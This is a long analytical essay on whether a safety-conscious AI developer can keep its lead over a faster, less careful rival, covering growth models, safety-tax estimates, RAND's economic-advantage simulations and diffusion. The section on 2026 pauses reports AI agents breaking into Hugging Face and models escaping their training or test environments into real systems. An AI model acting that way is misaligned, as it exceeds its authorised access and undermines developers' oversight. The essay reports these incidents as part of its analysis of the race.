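C loses half a month of its lead with each generation, so a three-month lead lasts six generations. If each generation takes five months to build and C spends an extra half month testing it, that is 33 months. If each instead takes 76% as long to build as the last, the lead lasts only about 20 months. Acceleration protects C's lead against a proportional slowdown, but with a fixed delay per generation it makes C lose the lead sooner. If build times kept shrinking at this rate without limit, R would complete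 infinitely many generations in a finite time, while the extra testing would limit C to finitely many.

In practice R would also face delays. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, and argues that it is highly unlikely to shrink to zero. If it has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability can't become infinite at a finite date. Training runs for the most advanced AI systems can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If neither developer's generation time could fall below three months, C's extra half month would never make R more than 17% faster.

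This limits the penalty but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues proved that when research labor depends on software from a fixed time ago, the long-run pace depends only on the delay and *r*. With *r* at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. With C's delay of three and a half months, it doubles about every 7.4 months, so R always overtakes C eventually.

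If both parties have the same delay and R is 10% faster at the research in between, the earlier tipping point still applies. Multiplying R's capability by (1 + e)^(1/b) turns its equation into C's, so C stays ahead permanently if its capability exceeds R's multiplied level throughout the first delay period, which means (lead ratio)^b is above 1 + e. C can keep this lead without anything becoming infinite, but only if its tests don't lengthen the loop. It could run them while the next generation is already in training, or use AI to make them faster as everything else speeds up.

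### Luck, ceilings and fixed resources

Under the growth rule, the two developers' starting levels and speeds determine who wins. But real research depends on discoveries that may come early, late or not at all. Li and colleagues replaced smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as capability rises. This randomness doesn't change the value of *b* at which growth becomes explosive, but it greatly changes when the explosive growth happens.

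In the paper's illustration, with *b* at 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, capability would reach infinity after 16.7 months if it grew smoothly. If each improvement adds 10% to capability, the middle 90% of outcomes lies between 13.4 and 21.0 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

If C starts three months ahead in this model and R is 10% faster, C would arrive about six weeks before R if luck played no part. A rough calculation from the spreads, assuming their luck is independent, gives C a 91% chance of arriving first if each improvement adds 1% to capability. The chance falls to 67% if each adds 10%, and to 57% if each doubles capability. Both the head start and the speed penalty therefore matter less when a technology advances in a few large breakthroughs.

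C may also find out late whether the feedback is in its favor. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% error rate, even if the observer already knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next. If each improvement is 1%, the observer must see 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves ten months on average. If each is a doubling, the observer must see nine, which takes more than 17 months and leaves less than two.

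Growth also has limits. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, allows the maximum efficiency of AI software to be from 50 times to 100 million times its level at the start of 2025. Suppose capability in the running example has such a ceiling, and b = 0.5. If the ceiling is 50 times C's starting level, C reaches it after 9.9 months with six times R's capability, and R catches up 2.2 months later. If the ceiling is 100 million times C's starting level, C reaches it after 11.5 months with almost four million times R's capability, and R catches up 2.1 months later. A higher ceiling therefore makes C's temporary lead in capability much larger but doesn't give C more time to use it.

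R can overtake C, not just draw level, if growth stops accelerating and then continues at a gentler pace. In that case R overtakes at month 34, as the first formula predicts. R also overtakes if growth keeps accelerating, but too mildly to ever reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of capability, which might describe researchers who benefit only slightly from having more colleagues. C's growth rate would then rise forever, but a rival that was 10% faster at every level of capability would still pass it.

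Finally, progress depends on chips, electricity and money as well as capability. These come partly from outside, and a party may have plenty of them without being ahead. Chan and colleagues report limited evidence that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. It's unknown whether they do, but if so, the size of each party's data centers could matter more than who has the better AI.

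More resources can also increase R's speed. Suppose R has 20% more computing power than C, progress is proportional to computing power, and R is still 10% faster because it takes less care. R is then 32% faster at equal capability, with the extra computing power accounting for about two thirds of the increase. C's three-month lead would require *b* to be above 0.53 instead of 0.18.

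## How much speed care costs

Nobody has measured the speed penalty for being careful, and the largest penalty that still lets C stay ahead depends on the feedback. With a three-month lead, C stays ahead permanently if the penalty is below about 22% when *b* is 0.39, or below about 5% when *b* is 0.1. A 1% penalty would therefore keep C ahead in both cases, a 10% penalty only when *b* is 0.39, and a 50% penalty in neither.

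### Safety tax functions

Some safety problems need solving only once. After builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could put up much larger buildings without inventing fire safety again. Other problems come back with every advance, as when new computer infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. *Safety tax functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both kinds with a curve that shows how much safety effort a technology needs at each level of capability. The curve levels off if the problem has a clean solution and keeps climbing if it doesn't. Most real problems are mixtures. Error-correcting codes, for example, solve the problem of noisy signals but always use up a little capacity.

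The safety tax is the ratio of safety effort to capability effort, both measured in money or researcher-months. At a 10% tax, a developer spends a dollar on safety for every ten on capability. According to the post, developers could fairly easily accept a tax that peaked at 0.1%, but a peak of a thousand times capability spending would need very serious coordination. If C's tax were 0.1%, R's were zero and speed were proportional to effort, C's three-month lead would last 250 years.

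The tax probably peaks partway through a technology's development. A powerless technology needs no safeguards, so the tax starts near zero. By the end, researchers have learned everything useful about building the technology and making it safe, so developers only have to apply what they know. In between, they also have to do the research that discovers the safeguards. There could be several peaks, or none if safety researchers finish before everyone else does. For AI, the author expects the highest tax when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

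C can lose the race because of a peak in the effort safety takes, even if care barely slows it at every other level of capability. Suppose that over some range of capability C has to put half its effort into safety, while R puts in none and so moves twice as fast. If C needs six months to cross that range, R needs three, so R erases C's three-month lead by the end of it. Karnofsky's advice to do the most demanding research early would help, but some safety work can't begin until the technology has reached a certain level.

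R also takes some care, so C's speed penalty depends on how much more C spends on care than R does. Each tolerated level of risk has its own curve. If people understand a hazard well, the curves lie close together, and a little extra redundancy makes C much safer than R. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be true of AI, the curves lie far apart, and C may spend several times as much as R without being sure how much safety it has gained.

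### Dividing a budget between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled parties that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a party spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, then:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A party's chance of winning equals its share of all parties' combined performance. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it causes no disaster, so at *s* = 9 it has a one in ten chance of causing one. A, B, α and β describe how well spending turns into safety and performance. θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax. A disaster harms every party, and in the main version of the model any party can cause one.

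If the parties are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because doubling both kinds of spending multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, this factor is 1.19 when θ is 0.5 and 0.71 when θ is 2. When θ is 2, a party that doubles its spending on performance has to quadruple its spending on safety to stay equally safe.

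When compute gets cheaper and θ is high, the parties shift toward safety, but not by enough to keep the chance of a disaster from rising. In a worked case that is not in the paper, θ is 2 and each of two parties would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. Each party initially puts 36% of its compute into safety, and the chance of a disaster is 8.7%. If the price of compute falls by three quarters, each party buys about three and a half times as much and raises safety's share to 50%. The chance of a disaster still rises to 10.8%, so a developer that devotes a growing share of its budget to safety isn't necessarily getting safer.

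If only one party gets cheaper compute, a small subsidy may make a disaster more likely. With a large enough subsidy, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because nobody else can compete and the favored party can focus on safety. Jensen and colleagues also considered a party that thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rival does, which fairly describes C. If the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried party is safer than helping its rival. If C is only somewhat more worried, helping it often lowers safety, since R may cut corners to keep up. Jensen concluded in his own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do much more good than simply changing the price.

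The three researchers checked their claims numerically at many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, the parties choose only once, at the same time. Nobody starts ahead and nothing compounds, so the model can't show how long C's lead would last. It also can't represent a safety tax that rises and then falls, because the tax needed for a given level of safety keeps rising as performance improves if θ is above α/β and keeps falling if θ is below it.

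### One or two percent of training costs

Two bloggers have disagreed about how much being careful slows the leader, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) looks at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

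Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion he allowed for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything. He added another 1% for what safety advocates would probably ask for next, including outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

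Alexander put the American lead in computing power at tenfold, which he took to be worth one to two years. If training runs cost 2% more, the lead shrinks to about 9.8-fold, a loss of three to six days by his conversion of compute into time. Letting China buy advanced American chips could shrink the lead to about twofold, so he thought people worried about safety rules were worried about the wrong thing. He made an exception for laws like Colorado's AI Act, which burden schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, and whose effect is hard to express in compute. He conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten burdens of 10% each could tip a close race. Compounded, they would make training about 2.6 times as expensive.

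*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of this but disputes the measurement. It argues that 1–2% would be right only if a company could keep safety work strictly separate from everything else it does. In practice, people have to coordinate with the reviewers, and each round of trial and error takes longer. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the blogger thinks it holds the business back by much more than that. More compliance work might also put off the young researchers the labs most want to hire.

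The blogger did not measure the strain on Facebook, and granted that the company presumably considers its lawyers worth it. Alexander's 1% also included an allowance for delay. The point about hiring may be backwards. A commenter who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want to build the technology responsibly, and that many had ended up at Anthropic. The sample is small and, as the commenter admitted, biased, but it agrees with what Karnofsky expected.

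The reply is stronger on speed. Alexander's contacts expressed delay as a share of training costs, but a delay that adds little to those costs can still lose a close race. His tenfold compute lead doesn't help C either, since a careful company may have no more compute than its nearest rival. If care slowed C by only 2%, a three-month lead would last twelve and a half years, but nobody in the exchange measured the effect on speed.

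### Why cost and speed differ

Safety's share of a developer's costs can overstate how much it slows research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In the numerical scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving that compute leaves about 71% of the pace. At the outset, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Doubling safety's share would slow capability research by about 5% if the extra compute came from that research, and wouldn't slow it if the compute came from customers.

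The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking compute for safety work only from customers, and relatively more of it early on, lowers this to 51% without delaying any capability advance. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service. The probabilities are judgments, not estimates from data, and the model assumes that total compute grows at the same rate even if customers are turned away, whereas a real company that did this would have less money for its next data center. Gan notes that, in one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. With that split, the best plan in the model is to take compute from capability research instead, which slows capability progress somewhat.

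Developers might also apply expensive safeguards selectively. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving them for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If safeguards made 1% of tasks ten times as expensive and left the rest unchanged, the system's total running cost would rise by only 9%. But the developer would have to recognize the dangerous tasks beforehand.

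When a precaution makes other work wait, it slows a developer by more than its cost suggests. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Waiting uses almost no computing power, but like any fixed delay per generation, it slows a developer proportionally more as generations get shorter. If a generation takes four months, a rival that skips the wait could be up to 12% faster, though probably less, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait.

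### Whether care can pay for itself

In ordinary software engineering, more careful work can take more effort and still finish sooner. *The cost of quality* summarizes estimates for safety-critical software, which takes about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product if a failure could kill someone. Yet organizations with mature, disciplined practices finish in little more than half the normal time. The effort figure comes from a formula for estimating software costs, not from a comparison of finished projects. A rival that adopted the same discipline but skipped the extra safety work would be faster still.

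Customers may reward care too. Jensen and colleagues say the safety tax could be zero or even negative, as with self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that performed well but wasn't safe. Alexander thought the safety rules he examined might even help the United States, partly because the security that stops an AI system from escaping a data center also keeps out spies.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release better models has pushed developers to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its developers intend. One such tool, Petri, tests a model in realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior, and a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave developers, for the first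 time, an alignment score to improve on. Scores for misaligned behavior fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable. Rinehart reports progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

He also draws on Aaron Wildavsky, who held in *Searching for Safety* that people discover what is safe mostly by trying things and correcting them. Each correction makes the next one easier. If that is true of AI, safety knowledge compounds as well, and a developer that has been careful for longer should lose less speed for each further bit of care.

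The scores don't show that competition caused the improvement, and xAI competes in the same market. Rinehart himself sees no guarantee that the trend will survive another large jump in capability. Buyers also reward only the care they can notice. They can tell whether a model follows instructions, but not how securely its developer contains models still in training. If buyers insist on a particular safeguard, R has to provide it too, so that safeguard no longer puts C at a disadvantage.

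### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, three months after Rinehart wrote, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the break-in as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so the break-in was not the only reason for the delay that followed. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI described pausing some training for two weeks and holding its largest planned run until August 28.

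On September 20, another OpenAI model found a way out of its closed training environment. The company paused training of its most advanced models until October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers care about both, which gives some support to Rinehart.

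Stops like these can cancel the advantage of going faster. If R is 10% faster than C, it loses its whole advantage by stopping for 9% of the time, or 33 days a year. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and eleven days add up to 25 days. With a 10% speed penalty, C would take more than eight months to lose that much time. Neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's work, so its real loss was smaller. C also has to avoid such stops, because it gains only from those R makes beyond C's own.

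Most of this delay comes from the decision to stop. A developer that ignored a break-in would lose little time unless customers, courts or governments forced it to pause. So incidents slow a reckless rival less than one that is only slightly less careful than C.

Anthropic also had to pause some of its AI training. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing says four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the tests connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then suspended some security tests and paused its riskier training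 environments. These episodes don't show which company takes more care, because a long pause may reflect a worse failure or a more conscientious response to it.

OpenAI has since made some of its precautions permanent. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has reserved "substantial compute" for continual attempts to break its own defenses, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but didn't say by how much. The company was still competitive. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving the previous version, and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

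*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The stock-market filing also mentions a pretraining delay of more than a month, which may be the same one, and warns that pauses could leave Anthropic behind its competitors.

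Six weeks is nearly half of C's three-month lead. If C stopped all its work for that long every year and R never stopped, R would be 13% faster, which is more than Karnofsky's 10% and several times Alexander's 1–2%. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining, and its researchers could do other work in the meantime, so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

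## What erodes a lead and what sustains it

So far, R has had to make every advance itself. Diffusion lets it skip work that C had to do, so R reaches C's level faster than C did, even if R is no better at research.

### Public ideas

Kokotajlo addressed this problem when he retracted his argument that leads grow. He imagined a leading project that produces 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from discoveries that everyone can use. In his analogy of two cars on a ramp, this is like a strong wind that blows on both cars and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

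Suppose C has 25 private ideas that R lacks, and everyone gains 100 public ideas a year. R needs about three months to match C's current total. Some years later, C's advantage has doubled to 50 ideas, but public ideas now arrive at 1,000 a year, so R needs only 18 days, about a fifth as long. Kokotajlo thought that a project making only a small part of the field's progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up. Doing so would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

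A project can try to keep more of its ideas to itself. Kokotajlo expected this to be easier for an AI company than it was for an industrial power, whose rivals had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy. Leaks and spying also depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. He accepted that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of public ideas. Secrecy is also expensive, because a project gives up the income from innovations it doesn't sell.

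### Trade

Trade helps a developer grow faster, but it also helps its partners grow. If the two sides split the gains evenly, the smaller one grows proportionally more. Suppose the careful developer has 63 units of output and its rival has 37. If trade between them adds ten units to each, the ratio of their outputs falls from 1.7 to about 1.55.

According to this argument, a party can grow much faster than its partners only while it is small. The "Asian Tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) grew faster than the world economy in the second half of the twentieth century, then slowed once their income per person approached that of other rich countries. Tesla could increase its revenue by about 50% a year for a decade because it started with a tiny share of the car market. A country that cut itself off from trade might still grow, with great difficulty, but a car company that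 did the same could not make any cars.

This argument depends heavily on the even split. If each side gains in proportion to its size, the ratio stays the same, and if C is the only seller of something everybody needs, C may take most of the gains. C also trades mainly with customers and suppliers, not with R, and their prosperity helps R only to the extent that R trades with them too.

Trade helps explain why Paul Christiano, who doubted that a single project or company could get far ahead, was more open to the idea for countries. He told Kokotajlo that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated. A great power contains many of its own suppliers, customers and universities, whereas a company depends on others for nearly everything, and its engineers can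 resign and join a competitor.

Kokotajlo replied that small organizations often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, not one that went to war with the United States. He also guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. For C, the difference between a company and a country matters mostly because it affects how fast R learns. Two companies that recruit from the same few universities will find it harder to keep secrets from each other than two hostile states would.

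### RAND's model of a lasting lead

A leader can also protect its position with things that are harder to copy than ideas, such as data centers. Sytsma (2026) modeled this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND about two rival economies after AI becomes able to do any human job. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own efforts. This advantage is economic and doesn't imply that the leader can conquer anyone.

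Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, measures how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, measures how widely their economies use AI, and the hardware gap, h, measures the chips, buildings and electricity available to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means they are equal. The gaps change as follows:

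rate of change of x = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)

rate of change of z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

rate of change of h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

y is the income gap between the two economies. Sytsma's λ and β are unrelated to the λ and β in the growth law for AI research. φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts three months to two years and then fades.

λx, λz and λh describe what each gap does by itself. If λx is −0.14, imitation halves the technology gap about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, and the gap feeds itself. The other terms link the gaps together. Running AI on a large scale teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI spreads more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ), and the leader learns only from the AI that its hardware can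 actually run.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

Deployment improves the technology, and better technology increases deployment. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and because of it the leader can pull away even though the follower is steadily copying it. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year by themselves. The outcome then depends on whether the product of β and ρ, the strengths of the two effects in the loop, is below or above 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both are 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the economies converge. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and any lead grows.

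When hardware is scarce, a different loop can keep the leader in front. Its higher income buys hardware, the hardware lets it run more AI, and the experience improves its technology and raises its income again. If λx is negative, this can overcome imitation when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

With λx and λh both at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to be above 0.6. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma likens to a wartime effort that puts 10% of national output into AI infrastructure, β only has to be above 0.2. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader but may also protect it, because the richer side can buy its way out of the shortage first.

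Sytsma compares economies in which capital moves almost immediately to wherever it is most productive with economies in which it builds up gradually. When hardware is plentiful, gradual investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop a self-reinforcing technology gap.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. Some ranges have a historical basis. The range for λz is based partly on smartphones, whose adoption took about four years to rise from 10% to 50%, and the range for λh on the time needed to build chip factories and data centers. The ranges for others, including β and ρ, run from no effect to a very strong one because no comparable technology exists.

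The table gives the share of runs in which the gaps shrank and the share in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gaps were growing but had not reached that level. A leader 100 times richer that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it every year.

| Length of head start | Gaps shrink, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gaps shrink, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
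|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In Sytsma's model, a longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but hardly changes how often the gaps shrink. This is because the feedback parameters in the model's equations determine whether a lead grows, while the head start only determines how large the lead is when the feedback takes effect.

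The percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, and they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive. The model can't converge when λx is positive, because λz is always negative and so λx × λz is negative. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, 1,942 (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, only 82 (about 5%) did, and the gap shrank in more than half. The 5% figure is the relevant one for readers who doubt that AI progress feeds itself strongly enough to outrun imitation.

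The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma began with estimates that automated research could make AI software progress about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of the extra progress matters for the overall quality of technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of it after imitation. That gives about 0.5 a year, which is how fast the gap would grow, regardless of its size, if only the leader had automated its research. But the equation multiplies λx by the gap, so 0.5 gives the intended speed only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate supports.

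All but two of the 82 runs without a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap through hardware. The flywheel rarely produces a gap this large alone, because growing deployment soon uses up the available hardware. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when AI progress contributes to further AI progress, and 14.5 years when it does not. Some of the faster cases take only three years.

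### When a follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He applied each policy at three strengths to the runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, and counted how many no longer reached it by year 20.

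| Policy | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on hardware but poorly against a self-reinforcing one. This is partly because even strong denial reduces λx by only 0.06 a year. Since λx can be as high as 0.50, denial can turn it negative only in the cases where it is smallest. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

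Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This best fits the cases with a positive λx, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it begins early and about an eighth if it begins when the gap is already fivefold. It fits the other cases less well, because there strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting dates, while moving from weak to strong denial triples its success.

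The model does not include any disadvantage from being careful. Sytsma assumes that both sides can deploy their AI reliably and does not model misuse, loss of control or AI that fails to do what its developers intend. The leader also has no permanent disadvantage in speed, so the model describes how C's lead might grow if C were no slower than R.

### Adding diffusion to the running example

The running example can include both diffusion and the speed penalty, in a rough calculation that does not come from any published model. Let G be the natural logarithm of the lead ratio. If *d* is the rate of diffusion per year, R's gains from C's work shrink G at a rate of d × G. While C's growth rate is close to *g*, G changes at about

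(b × g − d) × G − e × g

C gains b × g × G in speed from being ahead, and R gains e × g from taking less care. This equation is Sytsma's technology equation without the deployment term. It has b × g − d in place of λx and a permanent penalty in place of a temporary head start. If d is zero, C's lead grows under roughly the same condition as before.

C doubles its capability every four months, so *g* is about 2.08 a year, and a three-month lead makes G about 0.52. If R is 10% faster and *b* is 0.5, C's lead ratio initially rises only if *d* is below about 0.6 a year. At that rate, diffusion alone would halve G in 14 months. If *b* is 0.39, the average of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the limit is about 0.4 a year, and diffusion alone would halve G in 20 months.

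With exponential growth, R overtakes C after 30 months if it learns nothing from C and after about 18 months if *d* is 0.6. Diffusion then helps C, because advances spread only from the leader to the follower. If they spread equally well in both directions, the ratio of R's capability to C's levels off at about 1.4, a lead of less than two months. Without diffusion, C's share of the total would shrink toward zero. Secrecy therefore helps a careful developer that expects to stay ahead and hurts one that expects to fall behind, if its rival is just as secretive.

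The limit of 0.6 applies only at the start, because C's growth rate rises when *b* is above zero. In this case, the speed at which ideas spread today matters less than whether they will spread faster as research speeds up. If diffusion speeds up in proportion, as Kokotajlo's wind does, a lead that starts out shrinking keeps shrinking. If diffusion stays at its original rate because people still take as long to change jobs or copy a method, research outpaces it. Even with *d* at 1.2, C's lead ratio falls from 1.68 to about 1.5 over the first six months and then starts to rise, because C's growth rate has doubled by then.

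A related reason for caution about the value of *b* is that progress shared among developers can sustain itself even if no single developer's progress does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* measures this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, and if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die out.

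Suppose the number is 0.7 for each of two identical developers working alone, and each also passes on improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4. The number for their combined progress is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so that progress accelerates. The number for the gap between them is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so a lead fades. The estimates of *r* in the earlier table come from whole fields of research, in which people build on one another's work. They may therefore show that AI progress can accelerate but greatly overstate how much of the acceleration C would keep for itself.

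### Leads in AI so far

Historically, followers have usually narrowed the leader's advantage. Sytsma points out that imitation and diminishing returns eroded both Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, in Britain's case despite active efforts to prevent it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match the best American AI models at a fraction of the cost, although American export controls limited the company's access to chips. DeepSeek made up for having less computing power than the Americans by using it more efficiently.

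Sytsma nevertheless warns against reading too much into DeepSeek. A cheap method can help a follower catch up in capability without giving it more data centers or customers. If he is right, a lead in algorithms will erode first and a lead in infrastructure last. This is awkward for C, because being careful doesn't give it more infrastructure than R.

Evidence from older technologies suggests slower diffusion than the DeepSeek case does. The highest rate Sytsma uses for a technology gap closing by itself is 0.30 a year, which he bases on how quickly the results of corporate research become obsolete. C's three-month lead would survive at that rate if *b* were 0.39 or higher. It is doubtful that the same rate applies to AI companies. Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart is consistent with fast diffusion, but also with the companies having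 started at about the same time and progressed at about the same speed.

These leads can be expressed in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective computing power grows by a factor of 2.7, or 4.5 points per doubling. They cite estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add another factor of three. Together, these mean that effective computing power doubles every three months or so, slightly faster than C's capability does, and that the score rises by 16 to 18 points a year. A one-point lead therefore equals about three weeks, and C's three-month lead equals about four points.

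A change at the top of such a ranking doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying lead has changed. Suppose C and R each release a model every four months, and R is always three months behind. If R releases its model three and a half months after C's, R's model will be better than the one C has on sale, because it matches what C had in its laboratory two weeks after releasing that one. R then holds first place for two weeks, until C's next release. First place changes hands six times a year without either company gaining on the other. A careful company that tests its models for longer before release will also look further behind than it is.

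### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI does not yet speed up AI research much, C gains little from having the better system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the 6.5 points on Epoch's index. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort, which would have to be at least 15%.

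Only a rough estimate of the past productivity gain per point is possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one study that year found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

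If β in the growth law for AI research is about 1, this implies that *b* is about −0.4. Capability has kept growing quickly because developers have kept adding chips and staff, which R can do too. Suppose these additions hold C's doubling time at four months, and R is still 10% faster at equal capability. R would then overtake C after about 15 months even if nothing leaked, because the additions help both developers but R faces easier research problems.

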